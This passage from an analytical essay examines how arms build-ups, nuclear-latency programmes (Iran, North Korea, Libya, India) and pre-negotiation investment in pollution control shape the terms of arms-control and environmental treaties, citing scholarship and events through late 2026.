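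The Soviet Union agreed in January 1985 to return to the talks. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power two months later. From October 1986 he made a series of concessions, offering first to remove the missiles from Europe while keeping some in Asia, then to scrap shorter-range missiles as well, and finally to accept a worldwide ban. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

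The treaty left out the British and French missiles that Moscow had wanted to count. It also covered only land-based missiles, not the aircraft and sea-launched missiles in which, as Maurer notes, the United States was stronger. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

Supporters of peace through strength regard the treaty as their best case. Several American officials told Cooper that the deployments had been decisive, and one said that the Soviet Union would not have signed without them. Woolf answers that the change of leadership in Moscow mattered at least as much, since earlier Soviet leaders had responded to the deployments by leaving the talks. Cooper replies that the Soviet Union agreed to return before Gorbachev took over. He is right about the date, but the large concessions on terms came under Gorbachev, and American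 negotiators could only infer his reasons for making them.

Vigil, who drew on Soviet and European documents as well as American ones, emphasises the role of new ideas and personal relationships in Gorbachev's decision to give up the pursuit of nuclear equality. Those ideas and relationships explain the uneven terms better than the American missiles do. But without the missiles, the United States would have had no weapons of the same kind to scrap, and Gorbachev would have had to justify destroying the SS-20s for nothing in return.

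Public protest and allied politics influenced both tracks. Huge demonstrations in Western Europe did not stop the deployments, and may have encouraged Moscow to hold out in the hope that NATO would give way. But they also pushed Washington to make offers. In April 1982, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Reagan that he needed a dramatic proposal on long-range weapons to counter the peace movement and put him on "the side of the Angels". According to two former Pentagon officials, the United States proposed a worldwide ban because its ally Japan objected to a plan that would have moved Soviet missiles from Europe to Asia.

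### Reykjavik and START, 1982–91

Reagan's build-up also included new bombers, submarines and long-range missiles. In 1983, he added the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on space-based missile defence. US defence spending rose by 34 per cent between 1981 and 1986. The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) on long-range weapons began in 1982 but, as Woolf points out, made no progress while budgets were rising. They began to advance in 1986, when spending had levelled off.

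Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev offered to cut long-range weapons by half, including the SS-18s, and to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In exchange, he wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to keep research on space-based defences inside the laboratory. The two leaders seemed to agree in principle to eliminate all nuclear weapons. But Reagan refused to confine his Strategic Defense Initiative to the laboratory, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

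This was the moment to trade SDI if it was a bargaining chip, but Reagan hoped it would eventually make nuclear missiles useless, and he didn't want to give it up for a promise to reduce them. His refusal did less harm to the talks than it first seemed. In September 1989, the Soviet government dropped its demand for new limits on missile defence as a condition of START, and the two sides signed the treaty in July 1991. SDI never produced the shield Reagan wanted.

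*Negotiating Primacy* compares the two sides' positions in 1985 with the treaty they signed.

| Issue | US position in 1985 | Soviet position in 1985 | Result in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | No new limits | New limits as a condition of any treaty | No new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Deeper cuts than for other weapons | No special cuts | SS-18 force cut by half |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Ban on ranges over 600 km | Separate pledges, without verification, of no more than 880 nuclear ones each |
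| Air-launched cruise missiles | Permitted | Ban on ranges over 600 km | Permitted, with generous counting rules |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Ban | Permitted | Permitted, with limits on numbers and movement |

Cameron counts three American wins, one Soviet win and a compromise on sea-launched missiles that favoured the United States. The counting rules also helped the United States, because the treaty counted an American bomber as carrying ten cruise missiles even if it could carry 20. The treaty nominally limited each country to 6,000 warheads, but an internal Soviet analysis estimated that the United States could deploy 8,336 and the Soviet Union 7,380.

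Gorbachev knew how uneven the bargain was, and complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". He told the Politburo in May 1987 that the country was safe as long as it could retaliate, and that matching the enemy rifle for rifle would leave nothing for reform. Soviet diplomats already wanted to rely less on vulnerable missiles in silos, and the air force supported loose rules for bombers because it hoped for a larger role. By the summer of 1991, Gorbachev also needed Western financial aid. He was giving up weapons he thought mattered little to get things he cared about much more, and a leader who valued the weapons more might have refused.

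Mobile missiles, the one clear Soviet win, fit the leverage argument better. American officials admitted privately that they had no effective way to target these missiles and were unlikely to have one soon. The Soviet Union refused to give up the missiles, its best protection against a first strike, and the United States eventually stopped demanding that it do so.

Cooper and Woolf disagree about whether the United States traded away the MX missile. Cooper says the United States curtailed production and cancelled plans for mobile missiles because START had removed the Soviet advantage they were meant to offset. Woolf finds no evidence that Reagan ever planned to give up the MX, and notes that START did not restrict the missile. The cancellations came as the Soviet Union was collapsing, which reduced the need for the missiles regardless of START.

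The United States did trade the MX in the START II treaty of 1993, though the Pentagon had lost interest in it by then. Russia, nearly bankrupt, agreed to scrap every SS-18, which had been the main American goal for 20 years. These were the best terms the United States had won in any of its nuclear talks, but START II never took effect. Russian officials worried that they couldn't afford the forces they would need under the treaty, and they resented NATO's expansion and its 1999 intervention in Kosovo. Russia abandoned START II when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and it later developed a new heavy missile to replace the SS-18.

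### The case for leverage and the case against it

Cooper admits that his evidence is circumstantial. He relies on a repeated pattern in which the United States acted to close a gap and Moscow then became willing to discuss limits. He thinks the cost of the arms race may have helped bring Gorbachev to power, and that Soviet fears of SDI mattered more than the size of American budgets. But he also cites recent work by scholars who doubt whether the arms race drove the Soviet economy to collapse.

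Woolf's broader objection is that a weaker state has choices besides negotiating. The Soviet Union often expanded some forces while agreeing to limit others. She also doubts that a large economy is much of a threat by itself, because voters may not want to spend more on weapons and generals may prefer other kinds of weapons.

The three main successes Cooper cites are the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and START. These cases are not fully independent evidence, since the INF Treaty and START involved the same Soviet leader in the same few years. But Woolf's alternative causes do not rule out leverage. Economic trouble can explain why Gorbachev wanted an agreement, while American weapons affected what he could ask for in return.

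Cooper's argument is also narrower than "peace through strength". He recommends limited arming by a country that is behind or about to fall behind, to convince its rival that neither can win the race. He says seeking nuclear superiority would make an agreement almost impossible. The earlier cases are consistent with this. When the United States led in atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and MIRVs, it either proposed terms that would have preserved its lead or made no serious offer, and the Soviet Union went on to build the same weapons.

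### Promising new weapons to win votes for treaties

American presidents have also used new weapons to bargain with their own Senate, which must approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority. Cameron explains in *What History Can Teach* (2020) that modernising the arsenal persuaded some sceptical hawks that the United States could still defend its interests under a treaty. Modernisation also reassured allies, which gave them less reason to build their own nuclear weapons.

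In 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told senators that the Limited Test Ban Treaty could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing, which the treaty still allowed. The military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that underground tests continued, and the tests went on for almost 30 years. Laird made his support for the 1972 agreements depend on money for new weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Carter approved full development of the MX missile days before he signed SALT II.

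The Obama administration made a similar bargain over New START, a treaty with Russia signed in 2010. The administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear weapons. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, but Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who had pressed hardest for the money, voted against it.

Presidents have also made the opposite trade. In 1983, Congress agreed to fund a smaller MX programme after a commission combined it with plans for a less threatening single-warhead missile and for arms reductions. In return, according to *Negotiating Primacy*, members of Congress got mostly cosmetic changes to the American position in START.

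These bargains complicate the argument about leverage. If a president has to promise weapons to get a treaty approved, new weapons and treaties will tend to appear together even if the weapons had no effect on the rival. Weapons promised this way are also poor bargaining chips for the next round, since trading them away would break the promise that won the votes. The strategist Thomas Schelling complained in 1985 that negotiators had been arguing about numbers while new technology made a disarming first strike more feasible. In Cameron's account, presidents had to promise some of that technology to get any agreements approved.

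### After New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The two countries still observe some Cold War measures for reducing nuclear risks, but they no longer have a treaty that limits their arsenals.

The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Три в уме* ("Three in mind"), cites estimates of 4,400 usable warheads for Russia, 3,700 for the United States and 620 for China. The United States wants China to join any new limits. China says its arsenal is far too small for that, which Cooper interprets as a promise to consider talks once it has caught up. China is therefore doing roughly what Cooper recommends to the United States, building first and then negotiating from a better position. Russia wants to count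 British and French weapons, but Britain and France refuse because their arsenals are also much smaller.

Cooper proposed that the United States add 25 to 50 warheads to its existing missiles when New START expired and continue work on a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy. At the same time, it would propose a treaty with equal limits for the United States, Russia and China, at or below current American levels. He expects Russia and China to refuse serious talks while only they are expanding their forces.

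A build-up meant to restore balance is harder to design with three countries than with two. To match Russia and China combined, the United States would need about 5,000 warheads. This is roughly 600 more than Russia has and eight times as many as China has, so each could see the build-up as an attempt at superiority. Cooper avoids this by proposing equal numbers for each country, but limits near the current American level would let China build far more weapons than it has now.

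On 19 November 2026, President Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that nobody can win a nuclear war, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Trump, who had pushed for talks on "denuclearisation", conceded afterwards that "once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard to not have them".

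The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that the United States, Russia and China start with an agreement to give notice of missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the other two. China has refused to sign any new ones, but it voluntarily warned the United States and other countries before two missile tests in the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. A more ambitious step would be for all three to observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would probably stay below that number even if it loaded every launcher it has, so the limit would barely constrain it for now. But the three countries have no shared system for verifying compliance.

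## Weapons programmes used as leverage against stronger states

A weak state can't match a strong one's weapons the way the superpowers could eventually match each other's. But it can start work on a weapon that the strong state badly wants it not to have, and ask for something in return for stopping. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) lists governments that tried this on the United States. During the Cold War, Japan threatened to keep its civil nuclear programme unrestricted in order to recover Okinawa, and Italy did the same to get more military help. South Korea sought plutonium in the early 1970s to stop American troops from leaving. In 2015, Saudi Arabia promised to match Iran's uranium enrichment while asking Washington for a defence treaty.

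Other governments had not planned to use their programmes as leverage. Libya and Iran would have preferred to develop theirs in secret, and negotiated after other countries found out. A former spokesman for Iran's negotiators described the country's strategy as "turning threats into opportunities". A government that bargains with a weapons programme may therefore have started it for another purpose, and may still want it for that purpose.

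### Too little, enough and too much

A state that wants concessions for not building a bomb must convince the other side both that it will build the bomb if refused and that it will stop if it gets the concessions. Volpe argues that these two aims conflict. As a state gets closer to a bomb, its threat becomes more credible, but its promise to stop requires more proof. Its bargaining position is best when it is close enough to a bomb to worry the stronger state, but not so close that reassurance becomes too difficult.

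Suppose, for illustration, that the stronger state would lose 100 if the weaker one got a bomb. It will then make concessions for a deal in proportion to how much the deal reduces the chance of that happening.

| State of the programme | Chance of a bomb without a deal | Chance of a bomb with a deal | Most the stronger state would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory | 10% | 2% | 8 |
| Working enrichment plant | 60% | 15% | 45 |
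| Large stock of uranium, hard to account for | 90% | 65% | 25 |

Suppose the stronger state can also bomb the programme in either of the later stages. An attack involves a loss of 20 and leaves a 35 per cent chance that the weaker state gets a bomb, so the total expected loss is 55. If the weaker state has a working plant, the stronger state would still rather pay for a deal, but only up to 40. If the weaker state has the large stock, even a free deal leaves the stronger state with an expected loss of 65, so it attacks. Building the stock therefore reduces the value of a deal and makes an attack the better option. Good inspections could reverse this. If they cut the chance of a bomb under a deal from 65 to 20 per cent, the stronger state would pay up to 35 instead of attacking.

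Volpe tested the argument on South Korea, Japan and North Korea, and concluded that the middle range consistently corresponds to the ability to produce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Volpe (2023) extends the argument in *Leveraging Latency* and acknowledges that the strategy failed for many states. Fuhrmann similarly finds that latency works better when a state restrains itself.

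The table makes the theory look more precise than it is. Iran could produce enriched uranium for almost 20 years, and in that time it won its best agreement and also came under attack. Its history is a better guide to where within that range the danger begins.

### What Iran's centrifuges won

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, 3 to 5 per cent of most power-station fuel and about 90 per cent of the uranium in a bomb. In August 2002, an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment site at Natanz. The following year Iran suspended enrichment while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. In 2005 it proposed starting with about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but the Europeans and the United States wanted it to have none.

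Iran resumed enrichment in 2006, and the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions that December. By late 2013, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, had counted about 19,000 installed centrifuges, roughly half of them running. Iran was also enriching some uranium to 20 per cent, a level that takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

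Under the agreement of July 2015, Iran could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years, and to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years. It also agreed to cut its stock of enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. It removed the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium, and it accepted much wider inspections. By American estimates, the time it would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb rose from two or three months to a year. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear sanctions and accepted that Iran would enrich uranium on its own soil.

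That acceptance was a real concession, because in 2005 the same governments had refused to allow a single centrifuge. The sanctions relief mostly restored what Iran had lost because of the programme. Under the sanctions imposed over it, Iran's oil exports had fallen from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million in 2013.

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to it. The commitment problem here lay with the stronger state, because inspectors could check Iran's centrifuges but nobody could make the United States keep its side of the bargain once a new president opposed it. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then began to exceed them in steps. It resumed enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and reached 60 per cent that April, days after sabotage at Natanz.

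### Sixty per cent and the strikes of 2025

Uranium enriched to 60 per cent needs little further enrichment for use in a bomb. Iran had about 60 kilograms of it in late 2022. By June 2025 it had approximately 440, according to the IAEA figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, drawing on Agence France-Presse, reports that 400 kilograms could in theory yield more than nine bombs after further enrichment.

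In March 2025, Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, proposing new talks with a 60-day deadline. Talks began on 12 April, and the deadline passed without a deal. On 12 June, the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its obligations by failing since 2019 to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. These dates come from the IAEA's November 2026 report, in the version published by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

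Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA on 12 June about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. By November 2026 they had still not seen the plant and did not know exactly where it was. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but ended the inspections that could have shown what was left.

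Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. The two signed a new inspection arrangement in Cairo that September, but Iran declared it void on 20 November, when the agency's board passed another resolution.

### War and talks in 2026

In early 2026, the United States built up its own strength before negotiating by making its largest military deployment to the Middle East since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Iran's offers improved as the forces arrived. On 9 February, its nuclear chief said Iran might dilute its uranium enriched to 60 per cent if all sanctions ended. Later that month, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Mail.ru, Iranian officials indicated they might pause enrichment for up to three years and send the most highly enriched uranium to another country, possibly Russia.

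*Iran agrees to relinquish stockpiles of enriched uranium* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, quotes Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, as saying that Iran had agreed to turn its whole stock irreversibly into fuel and to let inspectors in. Report published the article on 28 February, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei in the first strikes.

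Iran may not have conceded so much. An Iranian official had said that it would export nothing and keep enriching, and Washington also wanted Iran to dismantle its three main sites. But if the mediator was right, the American build-up produced large concessions and the United States went to war anyway. A government facing a similar build-up will have more reason to doubt that conceding will keep it safe.

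Iran answered the attack with missiles and drones and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. After a ceasefire in April, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June. Geo News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026) gives its 14 paragraphs. The United States committed to ending all sanctions on an agreed schedule and developing a plan worth at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction. Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. Its enriched uranium would at a minimum be diluted inside Iran under IAEA supervision, and the two sides would discuss future enrichment later.

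Iran's negotiators had apparently learned from 2018, when the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal. Talks on the final deal would start only after the United States had begun to lift its naval blockade, permit oil sales and release frozen funds, so Iran would receive some benefits before it gave up any uranium.

Vice-President J.D. Vance announced on 22 June that Iran had agreed to let inspectors return, according to The Straits Times' *Vance hails ‘good foundation’ for Iran deal after direct talks* (2026). Fighting resumed on 8 July, and the memorandum collapsed, partly over navigation in the strait. By mid-November, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

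In TASS's *Iranian official reveals why Tehran did not respond to Vance’s proposal*, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's security council, says he did not answer a new American proposal because Vance had signed an earlier agreement and Trump tore it up. He doubted that another reply would lead anywhere. Rezaei has an interest in blaming Washington, and Iran's attacks on ships in July helped to end the ceasefire. Still, the theory predicts this complaint from a state asked to give up its leverage first.

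### When further building stopped helping

The American terms at each stage give a rough measure of what more enrichment was worth to Iran.

| Date | Iran's programme | American terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Enrichment suspended | No enrichment |
| 2015 | About 19,000 centrifuges, after enriching to 20% | 5,060 centrifuges enriching to 3.67%, relief from nuclear sanctions |
| 2022 | About 60 kg at 60% by the end of the year | Return to roughly the 2015 terms |
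| Spring 2025 | Over 400 kg at 60% | In Trump's public statements, no enrichment |
| February 2026 | Main plants bombed, stock unverified | Dismantle three sites and send all enriched uranium abroad |
| June 2026 | As in February, with Hormuz closed during the war | End of all sanctions, at least $300 billion, dilution inside Iran, enrichment left open |

Iran got its best nuclear terms in 2015, when it had many centrifuges and had only recently enriched uranium to 20 per cent. It later enriched to 60 per cent but got no better offer. Iran did win a small concession in 2023, when it slowed production of 60 per cent enriched uranium and the United States allowed $6 billion in frozen Iranian money to move to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange. Washington blocked access to the money after Hamas attacked Israel that October.

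The start of the dangerous stage is harder to date. In 2012, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly drew a red line at the amount of uranium enriched to 20 per cent that, enriched further, would be enough for one bomb. Iran stayed below the line by converting part of its stock to another form, so it seems to have thought that crossing it would be risky. After 2021 it went well past that level, and nobody bombed its plants for four years.

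By June 2025, Israel had also weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iran's air defences, which made an attack less risky. Trump had replaced Biden, who preferred to restore the 2015 agreement. Israel claimed that Iran was secretly working on a weapon, though the American intelligence chief had told Congress in March that it was not building one. Iran's growing stock of enriched uranium probably made an attack more attractive, but these other changes make it impossible to tell how large the stock had to be before an attack became likely. The terms offered to Iran had stopped improving years before the attack, which suggests that Iran could have stopped expanding its programme much earlier without losing leverage.

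The second attack fits the theory less well. In October 2026, the head of the IAEA said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its bombed facilities in either year, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. If so, when the United States and Israel attacked in February, Iran had lost most of its capacity and was not restoring it. The unverified uranium gave them a reason to attack, but so did Iran's weakness and its violent suppression of protests in January.

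The terms of June 2026 were generous more because of shipping than because of uranium. According to Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi*, Iran was still offering in November to reopen the strait within 48 hours once the United States ended its blockade and sanctions. The strait has an advantage over uranium as leverage, because Iran can reopen it and still be able to close it again. For the same reason, a promise to keep it open is hard to believe.

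Iran's stock of enriched uranium remains a problem for both sides. The IAEA has not been able to follow it continuously since June 2025. Even if Iran handed over 440 kilograms, inspectors could not rule out that it had hidden more without knowing what had happened to the stock since then. In RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, the security council's secretary repeats that none of it will go abroad. Iran may want to keep it as protection or as leverage.

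### North Korea and Libya

North Korea used a plutonium programme to bargain before it had tested a weapon. In 1994, the American government considered bombing its reactor complex at Yongbyon, but North Korea could have shelled Seoul in return. That October, North Korea agreed to freeze the complex in exchange for two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The deal broke down after the United States confronted North Korea in 2002 with evidence of a secret enrichment programme, and the power reactors were never finished.

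North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. It could still extract aid after that test, and in the following years it received more fuel oil for disabling parts of its Yongbyon nuclear complex. By 2017 it had tested a much more powerful bomb and missiles that could reach the United States. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle Yongbyon if Washington would lift the main UN sanctions imposed in recent years. Trump refused, and said the Americans knew of other nuclear sites.

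Volpe's account predicts this outcome. North Korea's arsenal had become too large and too well hidden for closing one complex to provide much reassurance. But the arsenal has made an attack on North Korea far more dangerous than it was in 1994. A government that cares more about survival than about concessions might accept that exchange. Few other governments could count on getting through the dangerous stage, because they lack the protection North Korea had from its artillery within range of Seoul and its border with China, which did not want the North Korean government to collapse.

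Libya gave up much less and got good terms for it. In December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would abandon his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The nuclear programme was years from producing a bomb. Most of its centrifuge parts were still uninstalled, and Western governments had intercepted a shipment of more parts two months earlier. The United States flew the equipment to Tennessee, lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

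In March 2011, NATO countries began an air campaign against Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament deal had been a way to make the country easier to attack. Khamenei made a similar point in March, contrasting Gaddafi, who had handed over his equipment, with Iran, which had refused.

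Both governments had reason to tell the story this way, but the case does not fully support it. The 2003 deal did not oblige other countries to protect Gaddafi from a revolt, and crates of centrifuge parts would not have deterred NATO. If he had continued the programme, he might have had a bomb by 2011, or it might have provoked an earlier attack. Other governments could reasonably draw the narrower lesson that Libya could not rebuild its programme when relations changed, while the countries that had lifted sanctions could impose new ones within weeks.

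The Libyan example also made later bargaining harder. In 2018, Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed it as a model for North Korea, which reacted furiously and threatened to cancel its first summit with Trump. The United States left the Iran agreement five weeks before that summit. When Netanyahu said in April 2025 that a deal with Iran should follow the Libyan pattern, he meant complete removal of the equipment, but Iranian leaders already associated that pattern with Gaddafi's death.

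### Building before a rule closes the door

A state may also build early because it expects a future agreement to exempt states that already have the technology. Such a state wants to keep the technology, so it does not need a rival to promise anything in return for giving it up.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains the best-known exemption of this kind. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified, including China, which had tested its first bomb in October 1964, little more than two years before the deadline. India first exploded a device in 1974, so it could join the treaty only by giving up nuclear weapons.

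The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date for nuclear-weapon status had passed a year and a half before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so it can't have caused a rush to test. A future date would have given every government with an unfinished programme a reason to hurry. The drafters avoided that problem, but they also showed later governments that those who build before negotiations begin may get permanent privileges.

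India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, too late to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supplier countries responded by forming a group to restrict nuclear exports, and for decades India had little access to foreign reactors and fuel. Its strength eventually won it better terms. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which had agreed to place 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and kept its weapons. This gave India much of the trade that comes with recognised status, but the treaty's definition did not change, so India remained outside it.

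On 27 March 2019, India destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, at an altitude of about 300 kilometres. Only the United States, Russia and China had done this before. Indian strategists had warned for years that a ban on anti-satellite weapons might, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, make an exception only for countries that had already tested. The foreign ministry came close to this argument in its published explanation of the test, saying that India, as a major space power with proven technology, expected to help draft future law on weapons in space.

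This is good evidence that Indian officials had future rules in mind, but it does not show that those rules were the deciding reason for the test. China's test in 2007 had given India a military reason to develop the weapon. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the successful test on television two weeks before a general election began. A UN expert group on preventing an arms race in space was meeting in Geneva that week, but it was not close to agreeing on a ban and ended without an agreed report.

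No treaty has yet rewarded India for testing anti-satellite weapons. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and that December the UN General Assembly called on other countries to make the same promise. India abstained from the vote, although a halt to testing would leave it with knowledge that most countries lack.

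## Technology regulation: investing before the rules are set

Governments and companies also prepare for talks about pollution, fishing and new products, and what they build beforehand affects what each side can expect if the talks fail. A country can sometimes get better terms without threatening an attack, just by continuing to harm its neighbours.

### Staying dirty to get a better deal

Suppose countries A and B plan to negotiate a treaty on pollution that drifts across their border. The treaty is worth 10 in all, and each country gets 2 without it. If they split the gain of 6 equally, each ends with 5. Now suppose A puts off cleaning up its power plants, so that without a treaty B would get 0 while A would still get 2. The gain from a treaty rises to 8, and an equal split leaves A with 6 and B with 4. B gets 1 less than before because it would be worse off if the talks failed.

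Delay usually also makes the treaty less valuable, because cleaning up later costs more. Suppose each country that stays dirty reduces the treaty's total value by 1.

| | B cleans up early | B stays dirty |
|---|---|---|
| **A cleans up early** | A 5, B 5 | A 3.5, B 5.5 |
| **A stays dirty** | A 5.5, B 3.5 | A 4, B 4 |

Each country does better by staying dirty whatever the other does, so both end with 4 instead of 5. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the arms race, except that the countries lose by staying dirty instead of by paying for weapons. A gains from staying dirty as long as doing so reduces the treaty's value by less than 2.

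The economists Wolfgang Buchholz and Kai Konrad published the classic model of this behaviour in 1994. In an earlier version, *Global environmental problems and the strategic choice of technology*, Konrad (1992) argues that a country may choose a technology that makes cutting emissions expensive, even if a better one is available at no extra cost. Other countries then know that it won't cut much on its own, so they cut more themselves if there are no talks and accept worse terms if there are.

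Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, study two regions that choose their policies now and negotiate later. A region with a lot of bargaining power puts off cleaning up for the reason in the example, a motive they call brinkmanship. A region with little bargaining power also has reason to delay. It expects to end up with roughly what it would get without a deal, so it prepares as if there will be none, and without a deal it would pollute more and need less clean equipment.

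In one of their examples, each region replaces polluting equipment in two stages, before and after the talks. If the regions are identical and the cost of replacing one more item rises in proportion to the number already replaced in that stage, delayed talks lead to three-quarters of the clean-up that immediate talks would achieve, and having no talks leads to half.

Emission permits can make delay worse. Before the talks begin, a government can sell permits for future years. Once it has the money, it has less reason to keep permit prices high by issuing few new ones, so other countries expect it to pollute more if the talks fail. In a simple version of the model, these early sales completely cancel out the cut in emissions that the later treaty achieves. Beccherle and Tirole therefore recommend that countries that can't agree on a full treaty at least limit early sales of permits and the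 right to save permits for later years. Limiting the right to save permits has a drawback, because saved permits help keep prices steady.

European governments faced this choice before the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009. They promised to cut emissions by 20 per cent from 1990 levels whatever happened, and by 30 per cent if the summit produced a satisfactory agreement. Beccherle and Tirole report that some observers thought the unconditional promise weakened Europe's position, while others thought it showed good faith and would get serious talks started. The summit produced no binding commitments, but the United States and China had their own reasons for avoiding them, so the outcome doesn't show which view was right.

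### The hold-up problem

A country that invests in clean technology may find that others take part of the benefit in later bargaining. Economists call it a hold-up problem when a party invests too little, or in the wrong thing, because it expects this. Suppose a wind farm costs 5 and would be worth 8 to two countries, A and B, together. If A builds it before they negotiate emission limits, B can argue that A should make the larger cut because it can now cut emissions cheaply. They end up splitting the benefit equally, so A gets 4 after spending 5 and would do better not to build.

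*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) cites a 2008 *New York Times* report as evidence that negotiators argue this way. Leaders seeking concessions said that countries such as Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy. This shows that leaders used the argument, but not that Denmark got worse terms or regretted building its wind farms.

Harstad finds that a series of short agreements can leave everyone worse off than no agreement. Countries that expect a treaty to reduce pollution see less need for clean technology, so they may invest less than they would if they expected no treaty. This is most likely when there are many countries and the technology is expensive and long-lasting. Countries would then do better to rule out talks in advance, but once they have invested, they all gain from negotiating. But in a simplified version of Harstad's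 model, Beccherle and Tirole find that if every tonne of pollution does the same damage, the prospect of talks doesn't affect investment, and a late treaty helps.

One remedy is a longer agreement. If A builds the wind farm after the countries have fixed their limits, it keeps the whole benefit until the limits expire and can expect half of it afterwards. Suppose the wind farm lasts 20 years and its benefit is the same each year. With ten years of the agreement left, A can expect 6 from it, which is the full 4 from the first ten years and half of the 4 from the next ten. With only three years left, it can expect 4.6, which is less than the cost. Countries would therefore stop investing in wind farms in the last five years of every agreement.

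Governments don't know what limits they will want decades from now. The first two periods of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, ran for only five and eight years, and countries update their pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement every five years. If an agreement has to be short, *Climate Contracts* (Harstad 2012) recommends stricter limits, especially towards the end, because a country facing a strict limit has more use for clean energy.

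Harstad's preferred remedy is to keep the old limits in force until the parties agree on new ones. In Harstad (2010), *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games*, countries first agree on limits so strict that they will later want to relax them. A country with little clean technology would then find the existing limits painful and have to make concessions to change them, while one that had invested could tolerate them. In the model, the best possible outcome involves governments repeatedly making ambitious promises and then loosening them. In a University of Oslo article, Harstad cites trade agreements as a precedent because they don't expire and governments renegotiate them.

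This remedy assumes that countries keep to the old limits if renegotiation fails, but Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol in 2011. When Harstad drops this assumption, clean technology also makes a country's promise to cut emissions more believable, because a country that needs less fossil fuel has less to gain from cheating.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. According to a common account, companies had already developed substitutes, which made the limits easy to accept. DuPont, the largest producer, began supporting international limits in 1986. If this account is right, investment before the talks helped the parties agree.

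In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2025) disputes the claim that substitutes were readily available. She compares research on CFC substitutes with research on molecules that have similar uses but are unrelated to ozone. In the working-paper version, patents on substitutes rose by 400 per cent and scientific articles by 500 per cent, relative to the comparison group, after governments signed the protocol. She concludes that the agreement caused most of the innovation, which reduced costs and allowed governments to tighten the limits.

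The two accounts are partly compatible. DuPont had cut back its work on substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely, and said in 1986 that it could bring some to market in about five years if there was demand. It may have accepted limits because it expected to develop substitutes, even though it had not yet done most of the work. Patents don't measure that expectation.

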